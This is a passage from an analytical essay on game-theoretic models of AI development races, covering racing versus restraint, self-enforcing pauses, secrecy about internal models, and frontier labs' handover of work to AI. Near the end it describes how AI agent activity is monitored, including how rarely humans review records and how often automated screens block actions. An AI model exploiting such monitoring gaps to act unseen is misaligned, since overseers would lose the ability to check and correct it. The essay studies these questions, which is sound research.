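to the advantage of leading. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If a state puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 55%, the premium is 0.5 and its preemption threshold halves, from 1.67 to 0.83. If it puts the rival's chance at 50%, the premium covers the entire cost of deployment. The state would then deploy an AGI with no value at all, just to stop the rival from going first.

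If each rival believes it is the safer one, a worse catastrophe makes the race faster, because it increases the premium on winning. Tan cites public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as examples of this reasoning. Two rivals can easily both believe they are the safer one, even though at most one of them is right.

The same formula has a more hopeful implication that Tan doesn't discuss. A state that put its rival's chance of success at 70% would have a threshold of 3.33, twice the original level, because it would prefer to leave such a dangerous step to a more competent rival. Convincing evidence that a rival takes safety seriously might therefore slow a race, although few states are likely to think an adversary has a better chance of success than they do.

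### What the thresholds leave out

Tan presents the model as an extension of the theory of investment under uncertainty, and V moves at random in it. But the thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, so V's movements don't affect them. Tan leaves valuing the option to wait for future research. The break-even level of 8.33 therefore comes only from the usual rule of going ahead once benefits exceed costs, which a lone owner has good reason not to follow.

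The model does contain something to wait for, because safety improves with the time τ spent on research:

π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ).

If λ is 10% a year, the chance of safety reaches 60% after about nine years and 64% a year later. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the yearly discount factor is again 0.9. Deploying at 60% is worth 1, while waiting one more year is worth 1.6. A state without rivals would wait the extra year unless the prize was worth more than about 33, four times the break-even level. Relative to a patient state, competition brings deployment forward much further than the suicide region suggests.

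The cancellation removes the size of the catastrophe from the decision, but not its probability, because an unsafe AGI also fails to produce the prize. If π falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the preemption threshold doubles to 3.33. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that precedes any larger one, would do little to slow the race. Tan treats such an event as evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be. But it would probably also raise both states' estimates of how likely one is, and by Tan's own formula that should make them wait longer.

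Tan leaves to later work the case where some actors have more to lose than others, but the loss cancels there too, as long as each state would lose the same amount no matter who deploys. Each state compares its own two positions, so this holds even if its rival is completely immune. If a state would instead lose 12 from its own failure and 10 from its rival's, its threshold would rise from 1.67 to 3. Tan's proposal to make the deploying state liable for an unsafe deployment relies on this difference.

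### A rival that might also wait

In Tan's model, the follower is a state whose rival has already deployed, and there is no payoff for the case in which neither state deploys. Tan explains that the race is already under way, so the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

Tan's own comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much follows from this. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back keeps the peace and loses nothing. Setting the worth of waiting to zero gives a threshold for a first strike of

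[I + (1 − π)D] / π,

which rises with D. With the same numbers as before it is 8.33 instead of 1.67. The catastrophe is just as large in both cases. It deters a nuclear strike, but not the deployment of AGI, only because Tan assumes that waiting leads to peace in one case and to the rival's deployment in the other.

If a state in the suicide region believes its rival will hold back, it does better by holding back too, because deploying there is by definition worth less than zero. So in the region where Tan expects both states to race at a loss, both could also hold back, and neither would want to deploy alone. A worse catastrophe widens this region partly by removing the incentive to deploy alone. When the prize is worth 10 and the loss from a catastrophe is 10, a state gains 1 by deploying, even if it is sure its rival will hold back. When the loss from a catastrophe is 20, the state loses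 3 by deploying.

Tan's assumption has some merit in a long race. If each state expects the other to deploy as soon as deploying breaks even, at 8.33, it would rather deploy at 8.3 and lose almost nothing than follow and lose 4. The rival can foresee this and deploy earlier still, and so on down to 1.67, as in the preemption games described earlier. But neither state starts undercutting if waiting together remains worth more to each than going first.

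### The worked example with two players

Extending the worked example to two actors who choose at the same time gives a value for waiting together. As before, the AI system is trustworthy with probability 0.6, the prize is 100, and waiting one period reveals whether the system is trustworthy. If a system fails, both actors lose 100. They have access to the same kind of system, so it is trustworthy for both or for neither.

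If both wait, they learn the truth and have an even chance of the prize, so each expects half of 54, or 27. If only one moves, it expects 20, and the other expects −40 because it gets no prize but shares the danger. If both move, each has an even chance of the prize and bears the whole danger, so each expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10.

| | Rival waits | Rival moves |
|---|---|---|
| Actor waits | 27 | −40 |
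| Actor moves | 20 | −10 |

An actor does better to wait if it expects its rival to wait (27 rather than 20), and to move if it expects its rival to move (−10 rather than −40). There are therefore two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both move, meaning that in either case neither actor gains by changing its choice alone. Tan's argument describes only the right-hand column.

How sure must an actor be of its rival? If the rival waits with probability r, waiting and moving are equally good when

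27r − 40(1 − r) = 20r − 10(1 − r),

which gives r = 30/37, or 81%. This is demanding. An actor that thinks its rival is 75% likely to wait will move, and if the rival reasons in the same way, both will end up with −10 when they could have had 27. Mistrust can produce the same race as Tan's cancellation effect, so the fact that the United States and China are both accelerating, which Tan offers as a puzzle that the model resolves, can't show which explanation is right.

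The size of the catastrophe now makes a large difference:

| Loss if the system fails | Moving alone | Both move | Left waiting | Confidence needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | −20 | not even certainty is enough |
| 82.5 | 27 | −3 | −33 | 100% |
| 100 | 20 | −10 | −40 | 81% |
| 200 | −20 | −50 | −80 | 39% |
| 500 | −140 | −170 | −200 | 15% |

If the loss from a catastrophe is below 82.5, moving is better whatever the rival does, so racing is the only equilibrium. Above 82.5, the larger the loss, the less an actor needs to trust its rival to wait before waiting becomes the better choice. But racing remains an equilibrium however large the loss, because moving is still 30 better than waiting against a rival that is certain to move. So Tan is right that fear of the catastrophe can't restrain an actor that is sure its rival will move.

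These figures favor restraint in one respect, because they assume that waiting reveals the truth. Suppose both actors rely on the same test, which is right 80% of the time. At a loss of 100, waiting together is then worth 14.4 to each, less than the 20 from moving alone, so restraint fails. At a loss of 200, restraint is possible again but requires 52% confidence in the rival instead of 39%.

They are also harsh in another respect, because they assume that the two systems succeed or fail together, so a second handover of control adds no danger. If the systems were independent and either one's failure would ruin both actors, the chance of disaster with two handovers would be 64% instead of 40%. Joining a race would then be worth −46, worse than the −40 from staying out, and waiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum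 LessWrong, makes the same point in a comment by its author. If the loser's AI could also cause the disaster, a high enough risk would leave mutual restraint as the only equilibrium. The case for racing "because they will do it anyway" therefore depends on the technical question of whether the first powerful AI would prevent or neutralise later ones.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, two AI developers race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, according to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

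### A dilemma or a problem of trust?

People who think the AI race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, works out when this description is correct. In the report's model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both suffer the same loss, c. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to x.

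Accelerating against a country that keeps to the baseline therefore gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If its rival is accelerating, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating too. The shared cost c drops out because the country would bear it either way. This is Tan's cancellation again, and here it clearly applies only when the rival accelerates. Suppose A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.3. The race is a prisoner's dilemma as long as c is below 20. Above 20, both countries keeping to the baseline is also an equilibrium, and the difficulty is coordinating on it. If the country that finished second still got 50, a shared cost of 10 would be enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium.

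Abraham and colleagues model how fast countries develop AI, which, unlike a handover of control, they can change later. Their report also considers a longer race in which AGI may arrive in any round and each country earns something in the meantime. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, a country that expects its rival to stay at the baseline will do so too when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

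where C is what a country earns per round when both keep to the baseline and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. The report's discussion emphasises the case where patience pays better in the meantime. For AI companies the opposite seems more likely, since a faster developer can sell better products before anyone reaches AGI. If accelerating earns an extra 2 per round and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the shared cost must exceed 38, not 20, before restraint is possible. If the chance is 50%, a cost above 22 is enough. Commercial income may thus be a stronger obstacle to restraint while AGI still seems far off.

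Tan responds that the RAND report describes the situation before a race begins, when countries can still choose whether to cooperate. But the algebra in the two papers is consistent. The dispute is over whether a country already racing would stop if it expected its rival to stop, which neither model covers.

The RAND model also assumes that both countries see the danger the same way, which may be its most important simplification. In the worked example, an actor that puts the harm from a failure at 200 is willing to wait if it is at least 39% sure that its rival will wait too. But if the rival puts the harm at only 50, it will move regardless, and the first actor, knowing this, should move as well. The risk of a catastrophe can restrain a race only if both sides take it seriously and each knows that the other does.

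*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the question to a single ratio. It compares building a superintelligent AI alone with a world in which nobody builds one, which it values at zero. If disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, both sides can hold back once the probability of disaster exceeds

1/(1 + k).

That is 50% if the two are equally large, 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who head Anthropic and xAI, have both put the danger at 10% or more. One commenter objects that the ratio may look different to the individuals who decide. For example, an ageing leader might see a fast route to superintelligence as the only chance of a much longer life.

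Restraint is easier than the post suggests when people learn during a pause, because the pause then has option value. In the worked example, a failure is as bad as a success is good, so the post's formula requires a 50% chance of disaster for restraint. But because waiting reveals whether the system is trustworthy, both actors can hold back once the chance of disaster exceeds about 35%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call the race a "trust dilemma". They say the American case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put survival first. They argue that these assumptions also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous, because it could lead to a war between great powers or the loss of control over AI. They conclude that cooperation is achievable, but the models support only the weaker claim that cooperation would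 be stable if both sides expected it. The worked example requires 81% confidence, which is more than most adversaries have in each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds only that risks which accumulate on the way to AGI "could create conditions for cooperation".

### More than two racers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a conclusion close to Tan's through a different argument. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would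 affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Extending the worked example shows the same logic. If n actors all hand over control at once to the same kind of system, each has an expected payoff of 60/n − 40. A single actor gains 20, but two lose 10 each and five lose 28 each. An actor that stayed out would lose 40, so all of them take part. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, unlike in Tan's, rivals react to one another. If a firm can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

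Additional actors also make it harder to wait together, because each can expect a smaller share of the eventual prize. With three actors and a loss of 100, waiting is worth 18 to each, less than the 20 from moving alone, so a third serious competitor is enough to end restraint. The loss would have to exceed 105 for three actors to hold back, and 123 for five. Above 150, moving alone is a losing bet even for an actor sure to win the whole prize, so restraint is possible with any number of rivals. The number of competitors therefore matters most when the loss would be serious but below 150.

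The effect of extra competitors on the danger is less settled than this suggests. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied players who compete through an unsafe activity that could destroy them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the main danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. One possible reason, based on the worked example, is that the reward for joining the race is 60/n. It falls from 30 with two actors to 6 with ten, when a small private cost of moving would keep an actor out. Polborn also finds that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable, which resembles the problem of the least patient actor described earlier.

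### When actors choose how careful to be

In Tan's model, the chance that an AGI is safe depends on how long research has lasted, and it is the same whichever state deploys. Earlier models let each team choose its own level of safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they published as an article in 2016, considered several teams that each try to build the first powerful AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. Its score is

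capability − safety,

and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster reduces every team's payoff to zero.

Suppose one team has a capability of 0.5 and another 0.3. If both are completely safe, the first wins. The second can win only by cutting its safety below 0.8 and accepting a more than 20% risk of disaster. If the first team expects this, it must also cut its safety to stay ahead. Unlike in Tan's model, the disaster doesn't cancel out here, because the winner's choice of safety affects how likely it is. A team that is confident of winning anyway therefore has a strong reason to be careful.

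The danger therefore depends on how much a team would sacrifice to avoid losing. *Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can increase this danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information about the other teams also increases the danger. In the example, the weaker team knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask in *Safety Not Guaranteed* when competing states will deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky version unless it catches up. But a capable laggard in a bitter rivalry takes dangerous short cuts because they are its only chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. Pawlina and Kort's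 model suggested that a clear lead gives the leader time to wait. When a catastrophe would be shared, that time is of little use if the lead also drives a determined rival to take dangerous short cuts.

They also find that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the danger, or even increase it, because states respond by deploying riskier versions. Something similar happens in the worked example if researchers raise the chance that the system is trustworthy from 60% to 70%. Moving alone is then worth 40 and waiting together only 31.5, so restraint is no longer stable. Both actors move at once and, despite the better system, face a 30% chance of a catastrophe they could have avoided.

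## Can rivals stop or slow down without an outside authority?

In the previous section's two-player game, each actor chose once, without seeing the other's choice. AI developers can watch each other for years and change course in response, so they might be able to stop even if no government makes them. Fudenberg and Koh quote two chief executives who seemed willing to try. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

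In theory, rivals can stop or slow down without outside enforcement if the danger is great enough and each soon notices what the other does. Two models from 2026 show how great the danger must be and how soon rivals must notice. In the first, firms can only stop for good, while in the second they can slow down and speed up again.

### A race that ends by itself

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms improve their technology at the same constant speed until each stops permanently. The yearly risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and ends once both firms have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built, but earns less as its rival pulls ahead.

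Suppose first that the rival's technology stops advancing. Continuing a little longer raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing all of them. The firm should continue as long as the percentage gain is larger than the risk. As the technology becomes more dangerous, the risk eventually grows as large as the gain. The ceiling of the race is the level of technology at which this happens for two evenly matched firms.

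The firms never go past the ceiling because both stop when they reach it. If one has already stopped, the other stops too, because continuing is no longer worthwhile even against a rival that stands still. If both are still active, each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop immediately, so it can end the risk and keep its place in the market. If it continued instead, the best it could hope for would be a rival that stood still, and even then continuing wouldn't be worthwhile, so both stop. This reasoning is called backward induction, which works out the last decision first and then the earlier ones. The same argument, applied to one firm after another, covers any number of firms.

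The argument requires no treaty or punishment, but it does require each firm to see immediately when its rival stops and to be certain that the rival reasons the same way.

### How high is the ceiling?

A race that ends by itself may still end far too late. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm at level x competes for a prize that grows in proportion to e^(βx), and its share depends on how far it is ahead. (β here is unrelated to the β of the option formulas.) The parameter γ measures how sensitive market share is to relative technology. When the firms are level, advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of

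β + γ/2.

Only half of γ counts because a firm that already has half the market can gain only from the other half. The yearly risk of disaster is λ₀e^(κx), so it starts at λ₀ and grows at the rate κ. Setting the two equal gives the ceiling:

(1/κ) × log((β + γ/2)/λ₀).

With β at 0.3, κ at 0.4 and λ₀ at 0.2, the ceiling rises from 1.0 to 5.5 as γ goes from 0 to 3. If one unit of technology takes a year, these are also the years that the race can last. The chance that a disaster strikes before the firms reach the ceiling is

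1 − e^(−(β + γ/2 − λ₀)/κ).

| Sensitivity of market share (γ) | Market share of a firm one year ahead | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |
| 3 | 95% | 1.4 | 5.5 | 98% |

The floor is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race reaches at least this level in every equilibrium. Where it ends between the floor and the ceiling depends on the equilibrium. The firms may stop together at the ceiling, or one may stop earlier and let the other go somewhat further, though not as far as the ceiling. In their calculations with these numbers, firms that stop in a fixed order stop at different times once γ exceeds about 1.8.

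Two firms that could bind themselves to stop together would stop at 1.0, whatever the value of γ. One firm's gain in market share is the other's loss, so only growth in the total prize is worth any risk to them jointly. Anything above 1.0 is therefore due to rivalry, which can raise the chance of disaster from 22% to as much as 98%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that knowing the race must end is little reassurance. In a market where a one-year lead brings 95% of the business, disaster would probably strike before the firms were willing to stop.

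### When a stop takes time to notice

Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the interest rate is 10%, and a firm's profit grows at 50% a year while it advances and shrinks at 25% a year while its rival advances. The risk is high enough that a disaster comes after one year on average. If each firm could see the other stop without delay, both would stop immediately.

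Measured in years of current profit, a firm's position is worth 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race until disaster strikes, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does. If the rival stops on discovering the news, and the average detection lag is T years, stopping first is worth

0.74 + (10 − 0.74)/(1 + 1.35T).

That comes to 9.1 with a lag of one month, 4.7 with a lag of one year and 1.18 with a lag of 15 years. With a lag shorter than 15 years, the race ends in every equilibrium. Beyond 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing, so endless racing becomes an equilibrium, alongside others in which both firms stop.

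A limit of 15 years seems generous, given that the firms expect a disaster within one. At that lag, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing the stop in time. But stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even this chance is enough. The limit shrinks when the danger is smaller. Fudenberg and Koh's formula for it is

(risk − own growth + loss from rival's progress) / (interest rate × own growth),

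which here is 0.75/0.05 = 15. If the yearly risk were only slightly above 0.5, the lowest level at which these firms would want to stop together, the limit would be about five years.

Faster detection creates a different temptation, which is to stop second, because the firm that stops last ends up ahead. The firms then fight a war of attrition like the one between Dai and colleagues' reluctant entrants, except that each waits for the other to stop. When detection is fast, a firm in the example gains about 7.5T by outlasting its rival but loses 7.5 for every year in which both carry on, so it will hold out only if it expects its rival to give in within about T years. Halving the lag roughly halves the time for which the firms run past the ceiling.

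Fudenberg and Koh's result for every equilibrium is less reassuring, because it limits the average overshoot only to a multiple of the lag, and that multiple can be large. In this example, with a one-week lag, their formula guarantees only that the average overshoot is below about five months. The chance of a disaster in that time could be as high as 36%. The true overshoot may well be much shorter, but a short lag doesn't by itself prove that the remaining danger is small.

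### Doubts about whether the rival will ever stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop once stopping was sensible. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a "crazy" type of firm that never stops. In AI, this could simply be a developer that doesn't believe in the danger.

Willing firms then have two ways to end the race. They can both stop on a date that each expects the other to observe, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. If the average lag is two years, the options are worth the following amounts in the same example:

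| What the firm does | If the rival is willing to stop | If the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on the expected date | 10 | 0.74 |
| Races past that date until it learns that the rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, with no expected date | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Keeps racing, with no expected date | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Comparing the first two rows, a firm should stop on the expected date if it thinks its rival is at least 9% likely to be willing. Comparing the last two, it should stop first if it puts that probability above 17%. These thresholds mark out three zones. When trust is below 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because neither way of stopping is worth the risk. Between 9% and 17%, firms may stop together, but they may also race forever, since neither would go first. Above 17%, endless racing between two willing firms becomes unlikely. The chance of it is at most

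(odds at the upper threshold / actual odds)²,

where the odds are the probability that a rival is willing divided by the probability that it isn't. If each firm is 50% likely to be willing, this limit is about 4%.

These thresholds are much lower than the 81% confidence required in the two-player table. In that table, waiting together was worth only slightly more than moving alone, while here stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. The comparison suggests that how much trust rivals need depends mainly on how much better the safe outcome is for the rivals themselves.

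Trust among firms that are willing to stop doesn't stop an unwilling firm, and as with the least patient actor, one such firm is enough to bring about the disaster eventually. If each of two firms is independently 90% likely to be willing, there is still a 19% chance that at least one never stops.

Faster detection can make matters worse. If a firm expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped, it has little to lose by racing until it finds out, which makes it harder for firms to stop together on an expected date. Suppose each firm thinks its rival is about 8% likely to be willing to stop. If detection takes more than 2.3 years, willing firms can still stop together. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. If it takes less than seven months, a firm that stops first can count on a quick enough response, and endless racing is no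 longer an equilibrium.

This result is probably not a strong argument against monitoring. In the example, shortening the lag makes the firms' position worse in this way only if trust is below about 12%.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A developer that halts its research can usually start again. In a companion model from September 2026, two firms can therefore choose how fast to advance at every moment, up to a maximum speed of 1. Knowledge of how to make the technology safe advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no risk as long as neither firm goes beyond the level that safety knowledge covers. Once either firm passes that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely as the gap widens. A firm that keeps to speed g at the edge of this safe zone is pacing, and one that always advances at full speed is racing.

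A firm's profit grows at the rate α when it advances at full speed and shrinks at the rate β when its rival does. (β has a new meaning again.) Two comparisons determine how the firms behave:

- If both race instead of pacing, each advances faster by 1 − g, so profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Racing together is better for both if the risk is below this amount.
- If one firm slows down while its rival races anyway, it gives up (1 − g)α in growth. Slowing down alone pays only if the risk is above this amount.

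These comparisons use an effective risk, which is the constant yearly risk at which endless racing would be worth the same as under the actual, growing risk.

If the model's unit of time is ten years, one numerical example has α at 20% a year, β at 10%, an interest rate of 30%, and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10%. Below 5%, the firms don't pace. Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, although both firms would prefer to pace. Above 10%, pacing is the only equilibrium, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

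Take an effective risk of 9%, in the middle range. One firm is exactly at the edge of the safe zone, and the other is a year of full-speed work behind. If the leader slows to speed g, its rival catches up after two years. The leader's options are worth the following, measured in units of ten years' current profit:

| What happens | Worth to the leader |
|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 |
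| The leader slows down, but the rival keeps racing after it catches up | 0.3396 |
| The leader slows down, and both pace after the rival catches up | 0.370 |

A company that slows down alone loses only slightly. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a plan with a similar logic, in which one company stops training more capable models and moves its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If the other companies don't follow, it resumes training. In the example, the leader loses about 0.005 if this attempt fails and gains about 0.025 if it succeeds, so the attempt is worth making if the rival is more than 17% likely to respond.

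Critics of unilateral pauses often suggest that a company should instead promise to pause if others do. Irving replies that such a promise is not necessarily easier to obtain than a unilateral pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' reactions, which companies seldom do.

### The threat of renewed racing

In the model, two pacing firms can deter each other from cheating by threatening to race forever once the other departs from the agreed speed. This threat is credible in the middle range, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Pacing can last permanently whenever both firms prefer it to racing, as long as neither firm's lead nor its distance from the safe zone has grown.

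In this version, each firm sees the other's speed perfectly, so neither ever has to carry out the threat. But between real companies, a false alarm could set off the permanent race that the threat was meant to prevent. More forgiving threats might avoid this, but they would deter less.

The firms must also pause early. Suppose the risk is a constant 9% a year whenever the leading firm is outside the safe zone. Two firms already outside the safe zone will pause only if safety knowledge can catch up within about 1.2 years. If it would take longer, the lost growth and the danger during the pause outweigh the later safety. A large lead can also prevent a pause. A leader at the edge of the safe zone will let its rival catch up only if its lead is less than about 2.9 years at full speed. Waiting would mean giving up that lead, unlike in Pawlina and Kort's model.

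Faster safety research helps in this model because a firm that paces gives up less growth. If safety advanced at three quarters of the firms' top speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 5%. At a constant risk of 9%, slowing down alone would then be worthwhile. This result is compatible with Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's less hopeful finding about safer technology, since in this model no firm can deploy more than its research has produced, and everyone can see the edge of the safe zone.

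Cooperation between firms doesn't always improve safety, however. When a firm's own progress raises its profits fast enough to outweigh both interest and risk, two firms can be in an equilibrium where they take turns racing beyond the safe zone. Each lets the other race because it expects to get its own turn. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they expose everyone else to more danger.

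### Hidden internal models

Companies usually finish an AI model before the public sees it. The September model includes this delay by assuming that each firm sees its rival's work only when it is released, L years after development. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then race unseen for L years. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can never close.

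Pacing survives if this head start isn't worth the danger that follows. With the earlier numbers and a constant risk of 9%, cheating is worth

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−0.24L),

while pacing is worth 0.4. The two are equal when L is 6.1 years. Repeating the calculation for other levels of risk gives the longest lag at which pacing can hold:

| Yearly risk outside the safe zone | Longest lag |
|---|---|
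| 5% | 0 |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is moderate. When the danger is 6%, hiding models for a year is enough to make pacing impossible, even though the firms would still prefer to pace. These firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to on-site outside evaluators. Even then, racing together remains an equilibrium, so disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

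Most of these lags are much longer than the delay before a company releases a new AI system. Secrecy could still matter more than this comparison suggests, because in the model only released systems earn money or cause harm. A company that used an unreleased system to speed up its own research would gain more from secrecy, and the system could do damage before any rival knew that it existed. Both effects would shorten the lag that rivals could tolerate.

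The tolerable lag may also shrink over time, so monitoring that was fast enough when a pause began may be too slow a few years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that pause together while their available computing power keeps growing. A country that secretly resumes can then advance faster than it could have at the start, which leaves the other less time to respond even if the capability gap hasn't changed. Closely matched rivals have less time to respond from the beginning, but clear leads made pacing harder in the September model.

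### From developing AI to handing over control

Both models describe how far firms develop a technology, not how much control they give it. A company could stop improving its AI and still hand control to its existing systems, or keep improving them while people still made the important decisions. The results apply best to human control if companies give AI more control as it becomes more capable, for instance because customers expect each new system to work with less supervision.

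In option theory, committing is the irreversible step, but Fudenberg and Koh's model treats stopping as irreversible, which they justify by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. If their firms were unsure how dangerous the technology was, part of the option value would favour carrying on, because a firm that had stopped could never make use of good news. An actor that keeps people in charge doesn't have this problem, and neither does a pacing firm in the September model, which can always speed up. But the firms in both models know the risk from the start, so neither model includes the gain from learning that makes waiting valuable to a lone owner.

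The first model's biggest problem is its assumption that danger ends when development does. An AI system that already has control could remain dangerous indefinitely. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in an extension where the risk stays at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped, so stopping only prevents the risk from growing. With the numbers used for the ceiling and an interest rate of 10%, the extension gives a ceiling only if γ is below 0.2. At 0.2, a firm one year ahead has just 55% of the market. If market share is more sensitive than that, backward induction no longer guarantees that the race ends. Restraint between rivals is therefore more plausible before they hand over control than afterwards.

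Finally, these firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Two firms that bound themselves to stop together would still accept a 22% chance of disaster, because the growing prize would make up for it. Suppose outsiders would lose as much as the firms in a disaster and gain nothing from the technology. Counting both losses would double the weight of the initial 20% annual risk to 40%, more than the 30% growth that comes with it, so the firms should never have started.

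## Are companies handing control to AI because their rivals are?

A company may let AI make more of its decisions only because AI does the work faster or more cheaply. Rivals are part of the reason only if the company would have kept people in charge for longer without them. AI developers are the best companies to examine for this effect, since they have delegated a great deal to AI and publish some figures about it.

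### What AI developers have delegated

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), divides AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. AI already does most of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share of code added to the company's codebase that was written by its AI, Claude, in the low single digits before February 2025 and at more than 80% in May 2026. By November 2026, the share was more than 90%.

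The share of research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Pistillo and colleagues take these numbers from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Reuters story on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.

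People review very little of what AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues infer from company figures that the share is less than 0.01%. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million records in total. Staff read about 50 of them, or at most one in a million of all records. At OpenAI, the share that people review is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

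These figures understate human involvement because they count only dedicated safety reviews, not engineers' checks of the work they asked for. Pistillo and colleagues also quote an Anthropic finding that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. And software screens each action before an agent carries it out. According to KSL, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions in August.

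People still make the main decisions, such as what broad direction research should take and whether to release a model, so neither company has handed over control in the sense used here. Going back may already be getting harder, though. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing. These are anecdotes, but they fit the earlier concern that people lose skills they stop using. Pistillo and colleagues report that developers expect AI to be able to take over the remaining steps in 2027 or 2028.

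### Why the last human step costs the most

Pistillo and colleagues argue that as AI takes over more steps, a developer loses more by keeping each remaining step in human hands. They base this on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit how much speeding up the rest can help.

Suppose a research project has ten stages, each of which takes people ten days and AI half a day.

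| Stages that people still do | Days per project | Projects per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 90.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 24 | 15.2 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 25.2 |
| 0 | 5 | 73 |

Handing any stage to AI saves 9.5 days, but the first handover adds only 0.4 projects a year, while the last adds 48. A developer that was happy to keep people in charge of a stage when people also ran the other stages may therefore find it too slow once AI runs the rest.

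The calculation includes only the delays that people cause. If every project also needs 20 days of computing that nobody can shorten, the last handover adds four projects a year instead of 48. Pistillo and colleagues themselves call computing power a clear limit on AI progress, which weakens their argument about what companies lose by keeping people involved.

The loss in output also comes from the time people take, not from their authority as such. If the one remaining human stage is a decision that takes a day instead of ten, the developer completes 66 projects a year, only 9% fewer than with no people. A company could therefore leave a few important decisions to people without losing much output. But people who have one day to judge work they took no part in may approve whatever AI proposes.

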